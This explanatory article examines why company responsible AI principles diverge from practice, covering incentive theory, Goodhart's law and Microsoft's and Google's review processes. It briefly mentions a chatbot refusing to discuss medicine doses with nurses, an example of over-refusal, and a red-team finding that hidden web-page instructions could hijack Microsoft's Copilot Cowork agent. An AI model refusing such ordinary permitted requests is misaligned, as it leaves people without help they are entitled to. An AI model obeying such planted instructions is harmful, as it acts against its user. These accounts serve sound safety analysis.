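# Responsible AI principles and workplace incentives: how targets, pay, training and engineering culture shape what companies do

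## Principles, targets and the gap between them

Responsible AI principles are a company's published statements of the values its AI work should respect, such as fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. Most large AI companies have them. These companies also set targets for their staff, mostly for shipping products and increasing their use, and decide pay and promotion partly on performance reviews. How far the published values influence people who work under such targets is a question for AI ethics and for the sociology and economics of organisations. Sociologists and economists had studied similar questions for decades before AI companies wrote any principles.

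Many companies began publishing AI principles around 2018, when Google and the German software firm SAP released theirs. Google's list included "Avoid creating or reinforcing AI bias" and "Be accountable to people". In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) place the growth of AI ethics in the context of that period's "techlash", a fall in public trust after scandals such as the one over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. By 2019 more than 20 firms had issued principles or guidelines, according to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020).

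Lists of responsible AI principles resemble one another. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, collected 84 documents from companies, governments, universities and others. Private companies wrote 19 of them, and 88% were released after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) summarises later reviews of other collections. One group of reviewers sorted 36 prominent documents into eight themes, and another found 17 recurring principles in 200 guidelines.

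These counts overstate how much the issuers agree. Jobin and colleagues found that under "transparency", some issuers called for releasing source code, others for explaining how a developer uses data, and others for admitting the system's limits. Data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Two firms can therefore endorse the same principle and commit themselves to quite different work, or to very little.

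A principle becomes more definite when a company turns it into a policy that prescribes concrete actions for its staff. Some early adopters had started to do this. SAP proposed a steering committee and an advisory panel, and IBM wrote questions for employees to work through, but Schiff and colleagues found only abstract commitments in the documents of Salesforce and the Nordic IT firms Tieto and Futurice. AI developers have since added risk management, evaluation benchmarks and incident reporting. Even so, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes organisations as still struggling to build their principles into everyday development and release.

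### How a software company steers its work

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number, such as weekly users or revenue, that a company uses to judge a team, a product or a person. Objectives and key results (OKRs) pair an aim with measurable results for a quarter or a year. A team that makes software for recruiters might adopt the objective "become the first tool recruiters open in the morning", with the key results of raising weekly users from 4,000 to 6,000 and releasing a new ranking feature by the end of September. Teams usually derive their goals from those of the division above them, so the things executives measure tend to reappear as smaller targets in everyone's quarterly goals.

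Once or twice a year a manager rates each employee, often with comments from colleagues, and the rating feeds into bonuses, share grants and promotion. Some companies keep OKR scores out of this process, at least officially. But a candidate for promotion still has to show results to people who may never have worked with them. This is easier for someone who launched a product, and can point to a date and a graph, than for an engineer who spent the same months preventing a harm. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, similarly complained in *Bridging AI Principles to Practice with ABOUT ML* that people with tight deadlines and ambitious quarterly goals often get no reward for careful work on ethical practice. The organisation campaigns for such work and gives no measurements to support the complaint.

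Product managers set their team's priorities and prepare its releases. They work between senior leadership and the engineers, designers and analysts who build the product. In many firms they have no formal authority over the people who build it and have to persuade them. Colleagues still tend to treat product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether an ethical worry gets any time. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) used interviews and a survey to ask product managers whether they see themselves that way.

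A product may have to pass a launch review before release, in which lawyers, privacy and security specialists and sometimes responsible AI staff approve it, ask for changes or hold it back. The review comes late, when changes take the most work and the sales staff may already have promised a date. By then the team may have run an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares their behaviour with other users' behaviour. If the test went well, the product manager brings measured results to the review, while a reviewer who suspects that the product treats some people unfairly often has no data to support the concern.

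### Decoupling, recoupling and ethics washing

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation has formal policies that its daily work does not follow. The term comes from neo-institutional theory, which studies how organisations gain legitimacy. In this theory, managers under outside pressure adopt the structures that outsiders expect to see and leave the work itself much as it was. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who introduces a structure for better teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. The pattern is not new to corporate ethics. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, points to legal compliance, privacy and diversity programmes, where companies also published high-level values, then created dedicated jobs, and then faced the question of whether they had changed anything beyond appearances.

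A second form of this gap may matter more for AI. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), the sociologists Bromley and Powell argue that the familiar gap between policy and practice has drawn attention away from a gap between means and ends, in which staff follow a policy faithfully but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Demands for transparency encourage this second gap, because outsiders now treat an ignored policy as a moral failure and managers therefore make sure that staff comply. Bromley and Powell expect the problem especially where outcomes are hard to measure. They also expect it to make internal structures more complicated, keep organisations in constant reform, and divert money and effort from their core goals. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a likely example of this gap between means and ends.

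Ethics washing is the narrower charge that a company uses the appearance of ethical commitment to improve its reputation without changing its practice. Publishing principles does not by itself amount to ethics washing. Smith and colleagues point out that the problem is the failure to turn principles into regular practice, and a company can fail in that way without anyone intending to deceive. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) distinguishes intentional decoupling from an emergent kind, which can arise when different parts of a firm respond to the same pressure without coordination. In both cases, outsiders see a published principle and an unchanged product. Anyone who alleges ethics washing therefore needs evidence of what managers knew and wanted, which outsiders seldom have.

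Recoupling means bringing policy and daily work back together. Drawing on the sociological literature, Smith and colleagues write that it typically requires outside pressure (through regulation, audits or public scrutiny), commitment from top management, or both. They add that the company should ideally translate either one into internal incentives, which can include targets, reviews and pay. Neither condition guarantees recoupling. *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999), a paper on corporate ethics programmes by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, argued that outside pressure encourages programmes that a company can easily decouple from daily work, while top management's commitment can lead to integrated or decoupled programmes.

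### From principle to outcome: a hiring tool

A hypothetical company sells software that ranks job applications. Its fairness principle can help an applicant only if it remains in effect through five successive stages.

1. **Principle:** the company declares that its AI should treat people fairly.
2. **Policy:** before each release, staff must compare the shares of men and women whom the tool shortlists, and the lower share must be at least 80% of the higher. (US employment agencies adopted this ratio in 1978 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination.)
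3. **Team objective:** the hiring team makes passing the test one of its key results for the quarter.
4. **Behaviour:** an analyst runs the test, engineers fix what they find, and the product manager delays the release if they need more time.
5. **Outcome:** qualified women reach interviews as often as equally qualified men.

Practice can depart from principle as soon as someone writes the policy. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 200 in each group are qualified. The tool shortlists 200 men, of whom 160 are qualified, and 160 women, of whom 100 are qualified. The shortlisting rates are 20% and 16%, a ratio of exactly 0.8, so the tool passes. But it shortlisted 80% of the qualified men and only 50% of the qualified women. The same tool would have failed badly if the policy had compared those rates instead. Either choice is defensible, and measures of fairness can conflict in ways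 that no engineer can remove.

A policy can also be sound but missing from everyone's quarterly targets. The hiring team already has to reach 6,000 weekly users and ship a release in September, and the fairness test is posted on an internal web page. The engineers assume that the compliance staff will run it, while the compliance staff, who have no access to the data, assume that the engineers will.

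Putting the test into the OKRs helps only so much if the team's next performance reviews depend on the launch. The analyst runs the test two days before release and gets 0.74. The product manager can miss the date or ask for an exception, or the engineers can keep adjusting the tool until it scores 0.80 on that test file, whether or not it would do so with the next employer's applicants. The last option is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

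Finally, women may still miss out even if everyone does the work honestly and well. Recruiters may read only the first ten names on the shortlist, or overrule the ranking when it surprises them. Customers in another country may receive applications quite unlike the test data. Schiff and colleagues describe the same difficulty with software that advises judges on sentencing, which developers may have built on data from one region and sold in another, and which judges may trust too much or too little. A failure at this last link is the gap between means and ends. If a company's records stop at the launch, this is the failure it will find hardest to notice from them.

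A company's targets determine how much of the chain its managers can see. An activity measure counts what staff did, such as the share who completed fairness training or the number of reviews they filed or tests they ran. An outcome measure tracks how the system behaves or affects people, such as the share of qualified women the tool misses or the number of applicants who are wrongly rejected. Managers have good reasons to like activity measures, because staff control them, they are cheap to collect, and the figures are ready by the end of the quarter. But the hiring company could report that 100% of its staff had completed the training while the tool went on missing half of the qualified women. Outcome measures are slower and noisier, and a team can reasonably object that it does not control whom its customers interview. Staff can also game them, as the adjusted test file shows.

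### Proposed causes, and kinds of evidence

Schiff and colleagues give six explanations for the gap in *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (2021). The first, which they call perhaps the most widely discussed, is incentives. Firms may put profit and avoiding legal risk first, and then lack the processes and culture to weigh anything else. The second is the complexity of AI's impacts, since engineers tend to look at one product and its direct harms, while many harms arise from several systems acting together over years. The third is a disciplinary divide, in which engineers define fairness too narrowly and social scientists define it too vaguely to implement. The fourth is organisational structure, which spreads responsibility across many people and separates technical staff from those whose job is to think about wider effects. The last two are poor handling of knowledge inside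 the firm and a surplus of ethics tools that nobody has time to compare. Their 2020 paper gave five explanations, with no separate heading for incentives. Even in the later paper, they resist the view that companies are simply cynical, and see a firm as a set of coalitions with mixed motives. They do not try to measure how much each cause contributes.

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, dispute the picture of a gap. They observe that researchers who speak of a gap build toolkits, guidelines and frameworks to bridge it, and that the problem has outlasted many of these. Their caution is fair, because a toolkit might help the hiring company choose a better fairness test but would not move the September deadline.

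It is hard to find out which link fails in real companies, because each kind of evidence covers only part of the chain. Economists can work out what staff would do under a given reward scheme if they cared about what the model assumes, but theory alone cannot establish whether they do. Company documents are good evidence of what a firm has promised and which committees it has set up. They are also publicity, and a reader cannot tell from the description of a launch review how often it has stopped a launch.

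Interviews and fieldwork get closer to behaviour and to people's reasons for it. Researchers have done a good deal of this work, and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews half a decade of empirical research. But interviewees may not be representative. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, and those who agree to speak may care more about ethics than their colleagues do. Surveys let researchers reach more firms and check whether incentives and responsible practices are correlated. However, the same respondent usually reports both, and firms that already take ethics seriously may be more likely to add incentives, so a correlation does not show that the incentives caused the practices.

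Experiments can establish a causal effect because the researchers decide at random who receives a code of ethics, a training course or a target. But they are usually less realistic, since a participant who spends twenty minutes on a hypothetical case has no promotion at stake. Data on executive pay concern real money and cover many companies over many years. However, the companies that tie bonuses to social goals also differ from the rest in other ways, and a chief executive's bonus is very different from an engineer's performance review.

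Histories of single companies can show what followed a change in targets, but firms often change their targets just after a scandal or the arrival of a new chief executive, and either could explain the result. Court cases and investigations can reveal internal messages that interviewers would never see. But they arise where something has already gone wrong, the lawyers on each side choose what to quote, and an allegation in a complaint is not a finding. Former employees who speak publicly may know exactly how a decision was made, but they may also have a quarrel with the people who made it.

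## What economic theory predicts about ethics targets

In the simplest economic models of incentive pay, a worker has one task and a bonus makes them work harder at it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what changes when the worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One example was a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly and teachers responded strongly to money.

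Staff at an AI company face a similar choice, since managers can count releases and users but not the harms that never happened.

### A worker with two tasks

A simplified version of the model has an engineer who puts effort e₁ into shipping and e₂ into preventing harm. The company pays b₁ for each unit of shipping and b₂ for each unit of harm prevention. The engineer also cares privately about harm, and m is the value they place on each unit of prevention for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for motives like this. They assume that teachers would teach some higher-level skills without a bonus, and that people may enjoy work up to a point. The engineer's effort has a personal cost of

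½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete. At 0 they don't compete, while near 1 an hour spent on either task makes further work on both harder by about the same amount.

The engineer keeps adding effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

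b₁ = e₁ + k·e₂

b₂ + m = e₂ + k·e₁

Substituting e₁ = b₁ − k·e₂ into the second equation and rearranging gives

e₂ = (b₂ + m − k·b₁) / (1 − k²)

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. So the engineer does some harm prevention only if the ethics reward and private concern together exceed k times the shipping reward. The table shows some results for k = 0.5.

| Shipping reward b₁ | Ethics reward b₂ | Private concern m | Shipping e₁ | Harm prevention e₂ |
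|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the engineer has no private concern about harm. An ethics reward half as large as the shipping reward has no effect. At 0.8 of the shipping reward, the engineer produces 0.4 units of harm prevention and ships a fifth less. If a company bases 90% of a bonus on shipping and 10% on ethics, the ethics reward is only about 0.11 of the shipping reward, and an indifferent engineer would ignore it unless the two tasks barely competed. Such a small weight may have no effect even if the company measures ethics perfectly and pays as promised.

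The last two rows describe an engineer who does care, at a company with no ethics reward. Raising the shipping reward from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts harm prevention from 0.13 to zero. The engineer cares as much as before, but shipping now pays enough that they spend no time on preventing harm.

These results depend on the tasks competing. If the same automated tests catch both crashes and unfair outputs, work on one task makes the other easier (k is negative), and a stronger shipping reward increases harm prevention. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that the case for rewarding test scores is stronger if the two kinds of skill are easier to teach together. Some AI safety work probably complements shipping in this way, but delaying a launch for another month of testing clearly competes with it.

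### Why harm prevention earns weak rewards

A company could raise b₂ until it was large enough, but measures of harm are noisy. A serious failure may happen once in several years and may depend on what a customer did with the product, so a careful team can look worse than a careless one. A large bonus tied to such a measure makes pay depend partly on luck, and most employees want compensation for that risk.

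For a single task that is worth 1 to the company per unit of effort, the best reward is

b = 1 / (1 + r·c·σ²)

Here r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the random error in the measure. Suppose r and c are both 1. If the company can measure shipping without error, it should pay the full 1 for shipping. If the error variance for harm prevention is 4, it should pay only 0.2 for harm prevention.

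This formula gives the best pair of rewards only if the tasks don't compete. When they do, the company has to choose both rewards together. With the same figures (k = 0.5, m = 0.4 and each task worth 1 to the company), rewards of 1 for shipping and 0.2 for harm prevention produce 0.93 units of shipping and 0.13 of harm prevention. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives rewards of 0.6 and 0.2 instead, and the engineer then puts 0.4 into each task. The total value to company and engineer, after subtracting the costs of effort and risk, rises from 0.53 to 0.64. Since the ethics reward is the same in both cases, the whole improvement comes from paying less for shipping, even though the company could measure shipping perfectly.

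Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a home renovation. Builders often finish late, and a homeowner could easily write a penalty for delay into the contract, but few do. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a penalty would make the builder hurry and neglect details that the homeowner can't easily check. If those details are essential and any attention the builder gives to speed comes at their expense, the best contract in the model is a fixed price with no bonus for speed.

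However, these rewards are the best ones for the employer. If the harm falls on people who aren't customers and are unlikely to sue, preventing it may be worth much less than 1 to the company, which would then have reason to keep its rewards for shipping high.

### Alternatives to an ethics bonus

Besides weakening the rewards for shipping, a company can assign shipping and harm prevention to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the tasks that are hardest to measure to one worker, with weak bonuses, and the easiest to another, with strong ones. The strong bonuses then can't distract anyone from harm prevention, because the worker who receives them isn't responsible for it. But they admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up work. A factory worker can always work faster by taking less care, and a separate inspector can't wholly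 prevent this. Likewise, the engineers who choose an AI product's training data and default settings make many of the decisions that determine how safe it is, even if the company has a separate safety team.

The company can also use rules. Many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working time. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, such restrictions partly replace rewards, and an employer should use more of them where performance is hard to measure. They suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to this difficulty. Similar reasoning applies to a rule that blocks a launch until the product passes a safety review, although their analysis concerns employees' private business.

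Suppose again that the shipping reward is 1, k is 0.5, and the engineer has neither an ethics reward nor any private concern. The company announces that nothing ships without 0.4 units of harm prevention. The engineer puts 0.4 into harm prevention and 0.8 into shipping, the same result as with the ethics reward of 0.8. The rule would work up to a requirement of about 0.67. Beyond that, the engineer would do better not to ship at all, or to spend the time lobbying for an exception.

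Staff can't trade off a launch-blocking rule against other goals, as they can with a target. A team that misses a fairness target can make up the lost points by attracting more users, but a team that fails a binding review can't launch the product, so it earns no points from it. Reviewers also have an easier job, because they only have to decide whether a product meets the standard, not grade everyone's contribution.

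Rules also have weaknesses. The engineer in the example has no reason to do more than 0.4, so a badly chosen standard can leave serious harm in place or hold up harmless products. Passing the review is also a measure that staff can game, as the engineers did when they adjusted the hiring tool to its test file. An executive can usually grant exceptions, and if that executive's bonus depends on launches, they face the same conflict between shipping and preventing harm.

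Some evidence from ordinary businesses fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. In a study of electronics firms, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. Neither finding tests the theory directly or concerns ethics.

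### Kerr on rewarding A while hoping for B

The management scholar Steven Kerr had made a less formal version of the argument in a 1975 article. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), collects cases in which organisations reward the behaviour they say they don't want. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications. Companies hope for a commitment to quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects". They also hope that staff will raise bad news early, but reward those who report good news whether or not it's true.

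One of Kerr's cases closely resembles a bonus scheme that gives ethics a token weight. An insurance company wanted its claims staff to be accurate. It gave outstanding workers a 5% raise, nearly everyone else 4%, and those guilty of gross negligence 3%. But anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the entire raise. Workers were fairly indifferent to the extra 1% for good work, but they made sure to turn up.

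Kerr blames such systems partly on managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards and partly on some work being easier to see than the rest. Kerr also lists hypocrisy, since some managers are getting the behaviour they really want. Kerr accepts that some employees will do the right thing without a formal reward, but says the employer is then "only a fortunate bystander".

All this rests on well-chosen anecdotes, and Kerr doesn't count the organisations whose rewards and hopes differ without any obvious damage. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have two contradictory goals and can be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. That might describe an AI company that pays for growth and relies on conscientious staff to restrain it. In the two-task model, this works as long as m stays above k·b₁, and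 fails once shipping rewards grow too large. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises a different reading of Kerr, common in accounting research, that measuring and paying for a behaviour is enough to get it, when companies also have other ways to influence what staff do.

### Goodhart's law

The discussion so far has assumed that the measure of harm is noisy but not manipulated. Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a measure under pressure. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, claimed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control behaviour, according to Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities,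 according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*. The social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar law, arguably earlier, and people in technology companies often mean his when they complain about Goodhart's. *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, by alexwlchan, explains that Goodhart's law is about the measure losing its value, while Campbell's is about the pressure to corrupt both the measure and the activity it monitors.

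Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a target can fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Each could affect an ethics target:

- **Regressional:** the measure differs from the goal, so choosing the best score partly selects for the difference. The team with the fewest reported incidents is probably careful, but it's probably lucky too.
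- **Extremal:** the link between measure and goal changes at extreme values. A chatbot that refuses more dangerous requests may be safer, up to the point where it also refuses to discuss medicine doses with nurses.
- **Causal:** the measure goes along with the goal without producing it. Careful teams may file long risk assessments, but ordering careless teams to write longer ones won't make them careful.
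- **Adversarial:** people deliberately game the measure, for example by classifying incidents as customer errors.

How bad this gets depends on how far the measure can depart from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which raising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur (the tails of the gap's distribution). If large gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from the gap and are a poor guide to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier paper's assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. When very large values of both are rare, dropping it doesn't change the nature of the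 effect.

A company should therefore worry most about measures on which a team can score very high without producing any benefit. The share of staff who have completed fairness training is one such measure, since a team can reach 100% in an afternoon by clicking through the slides. An error rate on data the team has never seen is harder to fake.

### When rewards weaken conscience

The two-task model treats m, the engineer's private concern, as fixed, so a bonus adds a motive without changing that concern. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) call this the separability assumption. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, they surveyed 50 experiments and found that it often fails. Incentives sometimes strengthen people's moral or public-spirited motives ("crowding in"), but more often weaken them ("crowding out").

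A small ethics bonus could be worse than none if it weakens the engineer's own concern about harm. Suppose the shipping reward is 0.6 and the engineer's concern is 0.4, which gives 0.13 units of harm prevention. The company then adds an ethics reward of 0.1. If the engineer comes to see safety as one more paid chore and their concern drops to 0.2, harm prevention falls to zero.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe several ways this can happen. An incentive may reveal that the employer distrusts staff or cares only about profit. It may suggest that the situation is commercial and moral considerations don't apply, or make people feel controlled. It may also affect how people acquire new values over time. In one experiment, children under two readily helped an adult reach an object, but their rate of helping fell by 40% after researchers rewarded them with a toy.

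*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a famous field experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After observing the centres for four weeks, the two economists introduced a fine in six of them, chosen at random. Parents more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels, or less than $3. Lateness in those centres rose to almost twice its earlier level and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine, while the other four saw no noticeable change. One explanation they propose is that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were late too often, and the fine gave them reason to believe they would face nothing worse. Similarly, a product manager who learns that missing the fairness target means losing 5% of a bonus has reason to believe that this is the whole penalty.

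The day-care study is weak evidence because it covered only ten centres and a later attempt to reproduce its result failed. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) found that fines reduced lateness and that the effect disappeared when the fines were removed. But it asked people online how they would behave in a hypothetical situation, and people may not predict their own behaviour well. Systematic reviews also disagree about whether pay crowds out intrinsic motivation, according to the MIT Press Reader's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. Crowding out is therefore a risk for a company to check for when it introduces an ethics bonus, but the evidence is too uncertain to make it a general objection to such bonuses.

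### Clear goals, and what the model leaves out

Psychologists who study goal-setting are more optimistic about targets. Over several decades, Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and others have found that people with specific, difficult goals usually perform better than people told to do their best. This can happen even without a bonus, because a goal directs attention and lets people see how they are doing. The two-task model leaves out this effect, since its engineer already knows what both tasks are and how to do them. In the hiring company, the engineers and the compliance staff each assumed that the other would run the fairness test. A clear goal assigned to a named person might have solved that problem without extra pay.

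The evidence for targets is less reassuring where the work is complex and quality matters more than quantity. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis covering 40 years of research, found that incentives better predicted how much people produced, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. A target may therefore get staff to run a bias test but do little to make them think hard about what the test misses. Experiments have also linked demanding goals to dishonesty.

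The simple model also leaves out colleagues. An engineer may refuse to ship a careless product because the rest of the team would think less of them, or because doing so would conflict with how they see themselves. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes count norms and identity among the motives that lead people to act against their material interests. They also report experiments in which participants pay to fine others who don't contribute to a common fund. These fines from peers can strengthen cooperation where a fine from an authority might weaken it. Team culture could raise m well above what any individual would feel alone, or lower it if the team admires people who ship regardless of the risks.

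The model also leaves out repeated dealings. Its engineer chooses only once how to divide their effort, and Holmstrom and Milgrom think this kind of model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Real employees work with the same managers for years, and can come to trust them or learn that they stop talking about ethics when a deadline approaches. In eight laboratory experiments, *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) found that repeated relationships strongly increased effort compared with one-off dealings. But incentive contracts could still reduce voluntary cooperation in those relationships, even after the experimenters had abolished the incentives. The main reason was that employers who had used such contracts offered lower wages. Workers responded to generous pay much as they had before.

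## What company documents show about turning principles into practice

In their latest public reports, Microsoft and Google mostly describe two of the ways economic theory suggests to protect work to prevent harm: separate staff and launch reviews.

### Microsoft's route to a release

Microsoft has six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. An internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, turns them into requirements. According to the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Microsoft first wrote the Standard in 2019, and more than 80 employees from over 30 teams recently helped to rebuild it. Its core requirements apply to every AI model, platform and application. Others apply only to particular kinds of system, such as agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) or chatbots that people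 may become attached to. A team building such a chatbot has to use techniques that stop it from behaving as if it were human.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Council meets every quarter under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. The other members are vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales. Below them, leaders in each division put policy changes into effect, and "champions" inside the product groups help colleagues apply the Standard day to day. Of everyone in this structure, the champions work closest to launch deadlines. If they also have ordinary product work, they face the two-task problem themselves. Microsoft's description of the programme covers what they contribute but not how their managers reward them for it.

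At Microsoft, a team that wants to release a generative AI feature first answers a short set of factual questions. Software then sorts the feature by risk and sends the team the requirements that apply. The team works out what could go wrong, tests for it, adds safeguards and documents the results, and reviewers check this work before release. The requirements depend on the team's answers, and a team in a hurry could make its product sound simpler than it is. Microsoft has added quality controls to check that each assessment suits the product.

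Microsoft requires a further review, as "Sensitive Uses", of products whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A tool that ranks job applicants would very probably qualify. Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' AI applications also include restricted uses, which are prohibited.

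Microsoft put Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for its user, through a Sensitive Use review because it could act on its own. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses. One risk they identified was that hidden instructions in a web page could hijack the agent. The product team tested the agent and added safeguards. Cowork now needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original request already included that approval, and it refuses to assess individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it in stages between March and June 2026. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks, but gives no scores and doesn't say what the resistance was higher than.

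The trade-off for safety was easier to see with MAI-Image-1, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Testers noticed that it could add children to scenes without being asked, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made its filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless requests. A team judged on usage has a reason to avoid that choice, so the case is some evidence that the process can change a product. But Microsoft chose the example and doesn't report how many harmless requests the filter now blocks.

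When something goes wrong after a release, Microsoft staff can follow one of 13 written playbooks. Employees can also raise AI concerns through a whistleblower process, which the company updated during the year. Responsible AI is a prominent topic in the company's general course on business conduct, and engineers, sales staff, lawyers and others have further courses, some of them compulsory.

### Google's launch forums

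Google describes a similar sequence but says more about its committees and less about local advisers. According to its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), launch requirements vary by product. An application that generates images or video has to mark them as AI-made, and one open to minors may need parental controls. Executives with expertise in responsible AI then review the test results and risks before deciding whether to launch. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) identifies some of the bodies involved. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, while applications go through central expert reviews and their own forums. A separate council of senior managers and board members advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence.

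Executives decide the outcome of these reviews, so the reviews can be no more independent than those executives are. Google doesn't discuss pay or performance reviews in the 2026 report, so a reader can't tell whether the people who approve launches also earn more when products launch.

Google's most detailed example of an impact assessment is for AlphaFold 3, a model released in 2024 that predicts the structures of molecules. The company consulted more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as virology and national security, about the model's benefits and possible biosecurity risks. The assessment estimated how likely and serious each risk was, and compared the model with tools that biologists already had. Google reports that a council of senior staff then reviewed the assessment.

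The company can also change the principles that these reviews apply. When Google revised its principles in February 2025, it dropped a 2018 list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Every review forum could have continued as before while the range of acceptable products grew.

### What the published numbers count

Most of the figures that the two companies publish about these programmes are activity measures.

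| Published figure | Source and period | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of employees completed the conduct course | Microsoft, latest edition | Activity |
| Over 4,000 attendees at more than 45 responsible AI sessions | Microsoft, from January 2026 | Activity |
| Nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features | Microsoft, July 2025 to June 2026 | Activity |
| Over 450 Sensitive Use reviews | Microsoft, July 2025 to June 2026 | Activity |
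| Over 100 red-team operations | Microsoft, 2025 | Activity |
| Over 350 exercises by the content red team | Google, 2025 | Activity |
| Over 300 research papers on responsible AI | Google, up to early 2025 | Activity |
| Over 600 full AI safety or security cases, from 11,000 submissions | Microsoft, 2025 | Partly outcome |

The last row comes closest to an outcome measure, since some of those cases involved real faults. Microsoft classed 13% of its cases as harm derived from AI and 28% as no vulnerability. But the number of reports also depends on how many people use the products and how hard outside researchers look for problems. If it doubled next year, the products could have become less safe, or the reporting system could have improved.

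The activity figures are hard to interpret. In 2025 Google reported that its content red team had run over 150 exercises but didn't say over what period, so the later figure of 350 in a single year doesn't show that testing more than doubled. Microsoft's 2,500 reviews average about 48 a week. Microsoft describes them in one place as reviews it conducted and in another as cases that teams submitted for guidance, which could involve quite different amounts of scrutiny.

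The most useful missing data for understanding incentives are the outcomes of product reviews. Microsoft breaks down its 450 Sensitive Use cases by subject (over 30% involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom products for customers), but not by result. Google doesn't report how many launches its forums reviewed or refused. A refusal rate alone would be hard to interpret, because a low one might mean that reviewers approve everything or that teams fix problems before the review. Data on how many launches reviewers delayed, and for how long, would be better evidence of whether they can resist deadline pressure.

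Both companies do publish outcomes when these reflect well on their products. Microsoft reports that its human resources staff handled 20% more cases with an AI assistant. Google reports a 90% drop in food insecurity after its flood forecasts triggered cash payments to over 3,250 Nigerian households. The two companies' main reports are much less precise about how often their products fail or cause harm. Microsoft says its reviewers found "only a very small number" of potentially harmful images among more than 2,000 generated by MAI-Image-2, and Google says Gemini 3 made "specific gains" in resisting manipulation. Google does publish some safety evaluations in separate technical documents.

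### What an international standard and a European law require

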